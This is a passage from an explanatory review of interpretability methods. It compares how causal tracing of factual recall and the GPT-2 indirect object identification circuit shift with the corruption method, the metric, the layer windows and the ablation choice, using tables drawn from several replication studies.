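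The exponential relation between logits and probability would produce a difference of this kind. If the right answer starts at a probability of 1%, a patch that adds 1 to its logit raises the probability by 1.7 points, and a patch that adds 2 raises it by 5.9 points. The second effect is twice as large in logits but about 3.6 times as large in probability. This last ratio falls as the starting probability rises, to about 2.7 at 10%. In the arithmetic experiments, token replacement left the right answer with a lower probability than noise did. If the same holds for facts, it would help explain why the two metrics disagree more under token replacement.

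Noise raised the peak near layer 16, but it reduced the last token's lead under both metrics. The ratios include every layer, so they don't show how important the last token is in the middle layers. Some of the total comes from the first few layers, where the effects are large because GPT-2's first MLP layer strongly affects the output on any task.

### What a window of layers adds

The ten-layer window is the third choice that affects the result. Zhang and Nanda measured a window's importance at the last subject token in two ways. They either restored all its MLP layers together or restored each layer separately and added up the effects.

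The original study used noise corruption and the probability metric. In that setting, patching several layers jointly gave a higher peak than summing the effects of patching each layer alone: 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, around layer 15. Across the other combinations of corruption, metric and window size, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum.

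Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers gives different results from restoring a single layer. When an experimenter restores only one layer, the next layers still add corrupted outputs, whereas restoring the whole window suppresses them. Several layers may also work together on a computation that none of them can do alone.

Measuring effects in probability could create part of the gap without either mechanism. Suppose five layers each add 0.5 to the logit of an answer that starts at 10%. Restoring any one of them raises the probability by 5.5 points, so the five separate effects sum to 27 points. Restoring all five together raises it by 47 points, even though their contributions to the logit only add up. The use of probability can't explain a gap in the logit difference, where such contributions would add up to the joint effect.

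Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and treating the result for a window of layers as their joint effect. Meng and colleagues took the negligible single-layer effects as a sign that information accumulates across layers. Their evidence fits a mechanism spread over many middle layers, but a peak centred on layer 17 doesn't show that layer 17 is special.

### Re-tests in other models and on other facts

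*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) is the closest thing to a reply from the original team, as Bau was one of the original study's two lead authors. It adopted subject swapping on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, to avoid off-distribution activations. In a typical pair, Pelé replaced Michael Jordan in a prompt about which sport the athlete played.

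Mamba is a recurrent network with no attention heads or MLP layers, but its residual stream still had a strong effect at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, and found that MLP outputs had an effect at the last subject token but not at the end of the prompt. The last subject token therefore still mattered in at least one transformer when the corruption method changed. However, they still measured probability and restored ten layers at a time.

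The choice of facts also matters. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues point out that a model can complete a fact correctly without remembering it, for instance by guessing a person's country from the sound of their name. They judged that 510 of 1,209 known facts of the kind Meng and colleagues had used probably allowed such shortcuts. In a further check, they found 365 facts that GPT-2 XL was unlikely to have memorised because their subjects were so obscure.

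They then sorted prompts into exact recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text, and ran causal tracing with noise on each group. Only exact recall gave a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, and the same was true in two Llama 2 models. This supports the original hypothesis, since the peak appeared only when the model had to remember something. But a mixture of recall, shortcuts and guesses also reproduced the original pattern, even though 67% of its prompts came from groups that didn't show it. Averaging over correct answers can therefore suggest a single mechanism even when the model handles the facts in different ways.

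Choe, Cho and colleagues (*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, 2025) used noise corruption and the probability metric on 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA families, they mostly found the same early MLP site as earlier work. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect, and they concluded that these models rely more on attention to recall facts.

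However, Choe and colleagues' tests gave conflicting results about the importance of attention. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they restored the residual stream and then held one layer's output at its corrupted value, as Meng and colleagues had done for whole sets of layers. This reduced the effect by 84% for the most important MLP layer, but by only 8% for the most important attention layer. They then zeroed five consecutive layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top 50 output tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention layers lowered this count substantially. Choe and colleagues trust the zeroing test more because it blocks the layers' output completely.

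All three results would also fit a mechanism in which early attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token and MLP layers then retrieve the fact. Restoring early attention would give the MLP layers a clean name, and zeroing it would leave them without one. Holding attention at its corrupted value would change little, because the earlier tokens of the name stay noisy in that test and give attention little clean information to collect. If so, Qwen could depend heavily on early attention without storing facts there.

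Newer work found the MLP site in a larger Qwen model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. Using noise, windows of layers and normalised probability, they found that the main early site in all four models was the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Early attention also made a smaller contribution in Qwen and the diffusion model built from it. Two other tests, one that disabled MLP layers and one that used gradients, supported the same location. The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even on facts where the paired models were equally confident.

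Mixture-of-experts models replace a single MLP with many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric on two such models, but patched only the last token of the prompt. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert accounted for about half of what its layer restored. In Mixtral, the expert they selected the same way helped less than the other active experts in its layer. Restoring a whole layer therefore doesn't show that any single expert is responsible, and Lu and colleagues add that the effects they measured don't identify where knowledge is stored.

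Evidence from several model families now suggests that early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token play a causal role, and the evidence from Pythia includes tests with swapped subjects. But all the re-tests that found this site measured probability. Of the studies discussed here, only Zhang and Nanda's measured logit difference across the subject's tokens, and it found that the last token had little or no more effect than the others. It is still unclear how narrow the site is and how much more the last token matters than the rest of the name. Park and Jo also found that the best layers for editing a fact overlapped with the traced site but did not match it, which casts further doubt on the claim that facts are stored there.

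## Which heads of the indirect object identification circuit appear or vanish when the method changes?

Methods can be compared head by head on indirect object identification because the task has an agreed list of components, the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues published in 2022. Fact recall has no such list, so it is hard to say whether a method has missed a component. Other researchers have since searched for the same 26 heads with different corruptions, metrics and algorithms. The list isn't ground truth, because it also came from one particular method.

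### How Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads

In their explanation, the model finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the two occurrences of "John" are the first and second subject, and "Mary" is the indirect object.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to search backwards from the output. They took replacement values from ABC prompts and let each change reach only a chosen receiver. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

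Wang and colleagues first used the output as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 at the last token sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check that the heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's weights. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, and they called these heads name movers. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference. These two heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its score, so the researchers called them negative name movers.

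The next receiver was the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had a large effect by this route. They attend to the second "John" and write information that makes the name movers attend less to the first one. Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. The information includes the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position matters more. Reversing only the position information took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the name information cut it to 1.77.

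Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' values, which hold the information those heads copy. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token after the first "John", as induction heads usually do. After a sequence A B … A, an induction head attends to B. Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, acted through the S-inhibition heads' keys, which queries are matched against. Their attention patterns were less clear, so Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" members of the same two groups. Finally, they looked for heads that affect the induction heads' keys and found 2.2 and 4.11.

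Wang and colleagues found the remaining eight heads only after they mean-ablated all three name movers together and saw other heads take over their role. Path patching alone had not revealed these eight.

| Group | Heads | What they pass on | Logit difference after removing the group from the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | to the token after the first "John": the name before it | 1.31 |
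| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 (fuzzy) | to the second "John": where the name occurred before | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8 and 5.9 (fuzzy) | to the second "John": the same, by another route | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | to the last token: which name and position to avoid | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | to the output: a higher score for "Mary" | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | to the output: a lower score for "Mary" | 4.07 |
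| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | to the output: mostly what the name movers pass on, when those fail | – |

The last column comes from a separate test in which Wang and colleagues mean-ablated a whole group within the circuit. In path patching, the name movers had the strongest positive direct effect on the output, but ablating them did less damage than ablating any other helpful group in the column, because the backup heads were still there. So even within the original study, a group's apparent importance depended on which of the two interventions was used.

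### Searching again with whole-head patching

Zhang and Nanda used ordinary activation patching to look for the circuit. They corrupted the second subject, either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding, and then restored one head's clean output at every position. The table lists the heads whose effects, averaged over 500 prompts, passed their threshold of two standard deviations.

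| Corruption | Metric | Name movers (3) | Negative (2) | S-inhibition (4) | Induction (4) | Duplicate token (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 5.5 | none |
| Token replacement | Probability | 9.9 | 10.7 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 5.5 | none |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 5.5 | none |
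| Noise | Logit difference | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Noise | Probability | none | 10.7, 11.10 | 7.9, 8.6 | 5.5 | 3.0, 0.10 (wrong sign) |
| Noise | KL divergence | none | 10.7, 11.10 | 7.9, 8.6 | 5.5 | 0.10 (wrong sign) |

Every detected head belongs to the published circuit, so the tests produced no false positives by that standard. But no single test found more than eight of the 26 heads, and the six tests together found nine. None detected a previous-token head or a backup head, and all of them missed two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. Zhang and Nanda concluded that path patching and extensive manual inspection were needed to find the full circuit.

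The previous-token heads are missing because of which token was corrupted. They act at the token after the first "John", and tokens in GPT-2 can't attend to later ones. Changing the second "John" therefore can't affect the heads' output at that earlier token, which is identical in the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring the clean output there changes nothing, even if the circuit depends heavily on it.

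Corrupting other tokens can make the missing name movers reappear. In a second experiment, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the indirect object and the first mention of the subject, leaving the second mention unchanged. With token replacement, the prompt becomes something like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Corruption | Metric | Name movers (3) | Negative (2) | All other groups |
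|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 | none |
| Token replacement | Probability | 9.9 | none | none |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none | none |
| Noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 | none |
| Noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none | none |
| Noise | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none | none |

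Five of the six tests now found all three name movers, but the S-inhibition heads no longer appeared. With token replacement, the reason is fairly clear. The corrupted sentence no longer contains "Mary", so restoring the signal for which name to avoid can't help the name movers output "Mary". Only restoring a head that writes "Mary" itself can do that. When the second subject is corrupted instead, both names are still there and the model lacks only the information about which one to avoid, so restoring an S-inhibition head does help.

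The detection rule may also contribute. Its threshold is two standard deviations, so a few heads with very large effects raise it for all the others. Heads 9.6 and 10.0 could have had a real effect in the first experiment but missed the threshold because the S-inhibition heads had raised it.

Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices of token. Wang and colleagues' ABC prompts changed all three names, which removed both kinds of information. Wang and colleagues also patched paths in the noising direction and held other heads fixed, so the two studies differed in more than the choice of token.

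### Why probability can miss a head that lowers the right answer

In the first experiment, when tokens were replaced, negative name mover 11.10 showed up under the other two metrics but not under probability, because a probability can't fall below zero.

After token replacement, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a negative head could lower it by at most 0.03. The average effect over all heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and a negative head was detected only if its effect was more than two standard deviations below the average, or below −0.027. Only effects between −0.027 and −0.03 could therefore be detected. Head 11.10 removed about three quarters of the remaining probability, but its score of −0.022 was not low enough to be detected. Head 10.7 was detected, so it must have removed nearly all of that probability.

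With noise, the model gave "Mary" a probability of 0.13. That left much more room for negative heads to show an effect, and patching with probability as the metric detected both.

The problem gets worse as the corruption gets stronger. With ABC prompts, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both negative heads, while logit difference still detected them. Zhang and Nanda conclude that probability must fail to detect harmful components whenever the corruption reduces the right answer's probability to almost zero.

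This can't fully explain the second experiment, where KL divergence also missed both negative heads, because KL divergence has no comparable limit and can keep growing as the right answer becomes less likely. Only logit difference found the negative heads under every corruption that Zhang and Nanda tried.

### Does noise break the mechanism?

Zhang and Nanda's suspicion that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms rests on three pieces of evidence from IOI, which differ in strength.

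On clean prompts, head 0.10 attends from the second mention of the subject to the first, which helps the model notice the repetition. When the prompt was corrupted with noise, restoring the head's clean output made performance worse by all three metrics, although the effect passed the detection threshold only for probability and KL divergence. Token replacement gave no such result. Zhang and Nanda point out that 0.10 is in the first layer, where it reads the noisy embedding directly, and that its usual attention pattern largely disappears. But the patch replaces the head's noisy output with its clean one, so the disrupted attention can't by itself explain the harm. Later components must also be responding to the clean output differently from usual.

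The second is the attention of the name movers. On clean prompts, they gave the indirect object an average of 0.58 of their attention. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the two names exchanged. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the first subject. Zhang and Nanda read this as disruption, but a working mechanism might also divide its attention almost equally between the two names if it lacked information about which one was repeated.

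To avoid this objection, Zhang and Nanda's third experiment restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine where the name movers attend. After token replacement, this brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04, a full recovery, and nearly restored the name movers' attention. After noise was added, it brought the logit difference to only 0.49, and the attention stayed abnormal. In both cases the name movers received the same clean signal, so a loss of that signal can't explain the difference. Zhang and Nanda speculate that additional corrupted information was reaching the name movers by other routes.

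This is the best evidence of the three that noise interferes with how the circuit works, though it comes from one task in one small model. In practice, noise changed the results for IOI only slightly. With logit difference as the metric, it found every head that token replacement found, plus head 3.0. The results differed more on the task with spans of years. With the same metric in GPT-2 small, token replacement detected five heads and noise detected eight, but only three heads were on both lists.

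### What ACDC kept and dropped

The search algorithm ACDC allows a similar comparison for edges. Conmy and colleagues ran it on 50 IOI prompts from a single template, with ABC prompts supplying the corrupted activations. With KL divergence as the metric and a fairly high threshold of 0.0575, it kept nine heads, which were all in the published circuit and were enough to do the task. They included name movers and S-inhibition heads but no negative name movers. Conmy and colleagues list previous-token heads among the nine in one passage but say in another that they were absent.

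Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 added the previous-token heads and the negative name movers to the circuit, which grew to 443 of 32,923 edges. The lower threshold also added heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. These could be false positives or heads that the original search missed.

With logit difference as the metric, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. Its deletion rule discards these heads because they work against the right answer, so removing them improves the logit difference. KL divergence avoids this problem because it penalises any departure from the full model's output, including an improvement. The same weakness in logit difference let some small circuits score above 15, while the full model scored 4.11 on these prompts.

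The metric that worked best for Zhang and Nanda in finding negative heads was the worst choice for ACDC. Zhang and Nanda measured the size of each head's effect in either direction, whereas the goal in ACDC was to maximize the score.

Conmy and colleagues also scored three algorithms on how well they separated the 1,041 edges of the published circuit from the rest. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly chance. Two of the algorithms were subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, and head importance scoring, which ranks components by a gradient estimate.

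| Replacement | Metric | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Corrupted prompt | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Zero | KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Zero | Logit difference | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC was the best of the three methods in the first row and close to chance in the last two rows. Changing either the replacement value or the metric removed most of its advantage. The performance of head importance scoring hardly changed with the replacement value and was slightly better with logit difference.

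These scores don't prove that zero ablation gives wrong answers about IOI. As with X-Proportion, the right reference circuit depends on the ablation, and Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit using ABC prompts. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit some important ones.

### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers study the same heads but test different things. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) kept Wang and colleagues' path patching method but changed the model, fine-tuning GPT-2 small on IOI sentences before repeating the search.

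After three rounds of training, the original groups of heads were still there and had become stronger. The new circuit had a logit difference of 11.50, of which newly recruited heads contributed 2.2. Backup head 10.10 had begun to act as a name mover, and its direct contribution to the output rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also grew stronger, even though they work against the answer the training rewarded. The groups are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights, but the study can't show whether another method would have found the same ones.

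*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used activation patching on the original model, restoring one head at a time at the last token and measuring the effect by logit difference. The clean and corrupted prompts had the same sentence structure but different names. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 had the largest positive effects, and 10.7 had a strong negative effect. The recovery score for head 9.9 was 1.02, and it was still 0.96 when the prompts were reworded.

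Munigety concludes that the experiment recovered the canonical circuit, but he singles out four of its 26 heads, and he calls 10.7 a backup head where Wang and colleagues classed it as a negative name mover. His design favours the heads he found, because patching at the last token can't reveal heads that act earlier in the sentence, and keeping the sentence structure fixed leaves unchanged the position information that makes up most of what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The result agrees well with Zhang and Nanda's second experiment, which also changed the names and found name movers and negative name movers.

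AI systems can now repeat some of this work, but their agreement with the published circuit is harder to interpret. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a list of 18 heads from the IOI circuit and had it design experiments to work out what each does. Its descriptions often matched the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude about the circuit, it listed the groups and their head numbers from memory. GPT-5, which judged the matches, also showed signs of having memorized the published findings.

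The agent's answers depended on the experimental results as well as its memory. Haklay and colleagues scrambled increasing shares of the results before the agent saw them, and its accuracy fell substantially once the scrambled share exceeded 70%. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that the agent relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise. The agent started from the published list of heads, so it could not have discovered that the list omitted a head or included one that didn't belong.

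In the same paper, Haklay and colleagues ran a more independent test of the groups, which uses neither a corrupted prompt nor an ablation value. They exchanged weights between pairs of heads on 40 prompts and measured how far the model's predictions moved. If two heads do the same job, the exchange should hardly change the output. They then scored how much closer heads were to members of their own group than to other heads, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groups had a modest score of 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups. Head 10.0, for example, was closer to the other name movers than to heads from other groups.

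Other researchers now treat the circuit as settled. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) intervenes on name movers 9.6 and 9.9 at several strengths and uses the published list of heads to predict which others should respond. It uses that list because other people had already assigned the roles, so the paper doesn't count as another search for the heads.

### How often each group turns up

The table below combines the searches of the original GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda's twelve tests are not independent, because they all used denoising on whole heads with the same detection rule. A head that rarely appears in their results may still matter a great deal. Removing the three duplicate-token heads reduced the published circuit's logit difference to 0.60, yet most of the tests either missed all three or gave head 0.10 the wrong sign.

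Some of the elusive heads also have support from a test that involves no intervention. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens and recorded where each head attended. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern. This confirms that these heads can do what the circuit requires of them, but not that the model uses them for IOI. Head 0.10 did not show its expected pattern in this test.

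| Group | Path patching | Second subject corrupted (6 tests) | First subject and indirect object corrupted (6 tests) | ACDC with KL divergence | How often found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | all 3 | 9.9 in 4; 9.6 and 10.0 in none | 9.9 in 6; 9.6 and 10.0 in 5 | yes, at least some | 9.9 almost always; 9.6 and 10.0 sometimes |
| Negative name movers | both | 10.7 in 6; 11.10 in 5 | both in 2 | only at the low threshold | sometimes |
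| S-inhibition | all 4 | 7.9 and 8.6 in 6; 8.10 in 4; 7.3 in none | none | yes, at least some | sometimes; 7.3 rarely |
| Induction | all 4 | 5.5 in 6; the others in none | none | unclear | 5.5 sometimes; the others rarely |
| Duplicate token | all 3 | 3.0 in 2; 0.10 in 2, with the wrong sign; 0.1 in none | none | not reported | rarely |
| Previous token | both | none | none | at the low threshold; accounts conflict for the high one | rarely |
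| Backup name movers | all 8, but only after ablating the name movers | none | none | not reported | rarely |

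## Does the published indirect object identification circuit pass when the test is changed?

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit, on its own, kept 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Other researchers have since tested the same circuit in different ways.

### How the circuit scored 87%

In the original test, each member of the circuit was a head at a particular token position. An induction head, for example, belonged to the circuit only at the second "John". Wang and colleagues kept these members, which make up 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. They replaced every other head output with its mean over ABC prompts (mean ablation) and let the MLP layers run normally. The average logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

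Wang and colleagues knew that a high score doesn't prove a circuit is complete. They also tested a simpler circuit without the negative name movers, the backup name movers and the "fuzzy" heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the published circuit's. The negative heads lower the logit difference and the backup heads raise it, so the errors from leaving out both groups probably partly cancelled.

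Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the two logit differences. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should stay close whichever heads are removed. They stayed close for random sets and for whole groups such as the name movers. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain them.

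This failure is hard to interpret because removing components from an incomplete circuit can make it complete under the formal criterion, as Niels and Iván show in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*.

### Changing one choice at a time

Miller and colleagues first noted that Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test left intact every connection between heads that were not ablated, including some outside the circuit, such as those from the previous-token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues also ablated the connections outside the circuit, the average score rose to nearly 150%.

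A score this far above 100% is no better than one of 87%, and here it suggests that the circuit is missing something. The two tests differ only in the extra connections from the circuit's own heads. The published graph omits these connections, which on balance must work against the right answer.

The median score was also well above 100%, so a few extreme prompts can't account for the result. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because the edge-level test at specified positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues proposed. They think such a score would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

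Resampling activations from individual ABC prompts gave lower scores than using mean activations. The difference was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues ablated heads (p = 0.00001), but not when they ablated edges.

The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more ABC prompts, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%. They suspect that the original code divided its prompts among the templates, which left only a few for each average. They attribute the lower scores with fewer prompts to traces of particular names that remain in the average and push the model towards particular wrong answers. This would also explain the lower scores under resampling, which amounts to averaging over one prompt.

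Miller and colleagues then ignored token positions, so each head was either in the circuit at every position or not in it at all. This consistently lowered the score.

Even with the ablation held fixed, the circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John", than when it came second. Wang and colleagues had averaged over both orders.

### Two ways to average, and the spread between prompts

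A percentage for a whole set of prompts can be calculated in two ways. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 4.5 on the first and 2 on the second.

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.25 | 93% or 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided, which gives 3.25 / 3.5 = 93% here. Dividing first and then averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. Miller and colleagues consider it more natural, but a single prompt can dominate the average. If the full model's logit difference is only 0.01 on some prompt and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%.

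The first method can hide large errors. In the example, it gives a score of 93% even though the circuit is far from the full model on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the IOI data, where few prompts scored close to 100%. Some scored above 10,000%, probably because the full model's outputs for the two names were almost equal, which made the denominator very small. This is a less likely explanation for the middle half of the scores, which spanned up to 50 percentage points. They argue that a circuit with this much variation matches the model on average partly because very high and very low scores cancel out.

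### Two other circuits under the same re-tests

Heimersheim and Janiak's docstring circuit, found in a four-layer model, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. When they resampled whole heads at all token positions, the circuit ranked the correct name first on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model.

The result changed greatly when Miller and colleagues ablated edges. The circuit scored much higher with mean activations than with resampled ones, so the original researchers could have ended up more or less confident in it depending on which they used. Keeping the circuit's heads active only at their specified positions sharply lowered the score, which suggests that the heads also matter at other positions in the prompt. The same restriction had raised the score for IOI, so neither way of handling positions is always the stricter test.

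The third circuit comes from Nanda and colleagues' study of how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With resampled activations outside the circuit, its accuracy was 0%, far below its accuracy with means. This is most likely because the resampled activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they support a wrong answer, and the circuit has to outweigh everything else in the model. Ablating the whole model with means leaves it guessing, with about 33% accuracy, so under mean ablation the circuit only has to make the correct sport slightly more likely than the other two.

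Miller and colleagues don't think this refutes the original finding, because Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where recall happens, not a circuit that could work alone. When Miller and colleagues ablated the circuit itself, performance collapsed with both replacement values, which supports the original claim about where recall happens.

### Searching for the worst prompts

A circuit can do well on average and still fail badly on some inputs, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which three published circuits did worst. They resampled every edge outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. They tested a million matched pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a million mixed pairs. The corrupted IOI prompt in a matched pair had different names but the same place and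 object, while a mixed pair could combine any clean prompt with any corrupted one.

| Circuit | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: worst | Mixed pairs: mean | Mixed pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Spans of years | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixed pairs by noting that, in Wang and colleagues' explanation, the model finds the indirect object without using the place or the object, so replacing them should do no harm. But a replacement can add information as well as delete it. One of the worst mixed pairs combined "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with a corrupted prompt in which Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink. The full model answered "Tiffany", while the circuit's top answer was "them".

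"Them" was the circuit's top answer in eight of the ten worst mixed pairs. It is a natural ending for the corrupted sentence, in which a third person gives something to the first two. The circuit apparently received enough of the corrupted sentence to start completing it instead. The logit difference would not show this error, because it compares only the two names.

The mixed figures may also be too high. In two of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's listed scores rank the right name first, which is incompatible with a divergence above 13.

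The matched pairs are therefore better evidence against the circuit. The circuit did well on most of them, and 99% had a divergence below about 2.5, but the worst was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the worst pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the full model gave the right name and the circuit confidently repeated the subject, which is the mistake that the S-inhibition heads are supposed to prevent. The prompts were ordinary sentences from the original task.

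The circuit did especially badly in the mixed test on prompts in which someone gives a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. This is a hypothesis, since they did not look for those components. Some basketball prompts were also among the worst, and the dataset contained only eight objects.

### Why small circuits are more sensitive to the replacement

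A more recent example shows how completely a score can depend on the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains a small set of extra weights so that a model can perform a task through fewer edges. During training and testing, the closed edges carry activations from a matched corrupted prompt. On the docstring task, the resulting circuits in Gemma-3-1B and two Llama 3.2 models were 97–100% accurate.

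Senthil Kumar then repeated the test with mean ablation. A 64-edge docstring circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge one in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, but a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

The extra weights may have adapted to the corrupted activations they received in training, which would make mean activations an unfamiliar input. But circuits from unmodified models were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share of edges, and those that tolerated other replacements generally kept most of the graph. Senthil Kumar concludes that the pattern is consistent with sensitivity growing as more edges are ablated.

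This would happen because replacement errors add up. Suppose a component sums 100 inputs and each replacement is off by 0.1. Replacing 5 inputs shifts the sum by at most 0.5, while replacing 95 can shift it by 9.5 and leaves only 5 original inputs to counteract the change. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, but the typical shift still grows from about 0.2 to about 1. Later components that process the shifted sum can enlarge the error.

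The choice of replacement makes a limited difference when an experimenter ablates one head, because most of the input to later components is not replaced. The choice can matter more in a test of a small circuit, where nearly all of that input is replaced. The IOI test comes close to this for attention heads, since it keeps only 1.1% of the pairs of head and position.

### Is the circuit wrong, or is each test a different task?

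Miller and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that the ablation partly defines the task, as it did in the compiled network where one edge carried only positional information. The sports circuit fits this account well, because breaking a three-way tie and overcoming a wrong answer are different tasks. The large gap between matched and mixed pairs in the adversarial test also fits it well.

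In a comment on Miller and colleagues' post about their paper, a reader suggested that mean and resample ablation both approximate the circuit's expected output over all possible corrupted activations, using little compute. Mean ablation averages the activations first and runs the model once, while resampling runs the model on a single draw. If researchers want to measure that expected output, a gap between the two methods is an approximation error and does not show that the task has changed. Miller and colleagues replied that resampling biases the model towards a particular wrong output. That is true of a single draw, but averaging the outputs over many draws would remove much of the bias towards any one name.

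The spread between prompts, the effect of name order and the failures on matched pairs can't be due to a change of task, because they all occurred within a single test that used the same ablation throughout. They show that the circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour across the task it was meant to explain.

Statistical tests by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point the same way. They tested six circuits against three ideals:

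- *Equivalence:* on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
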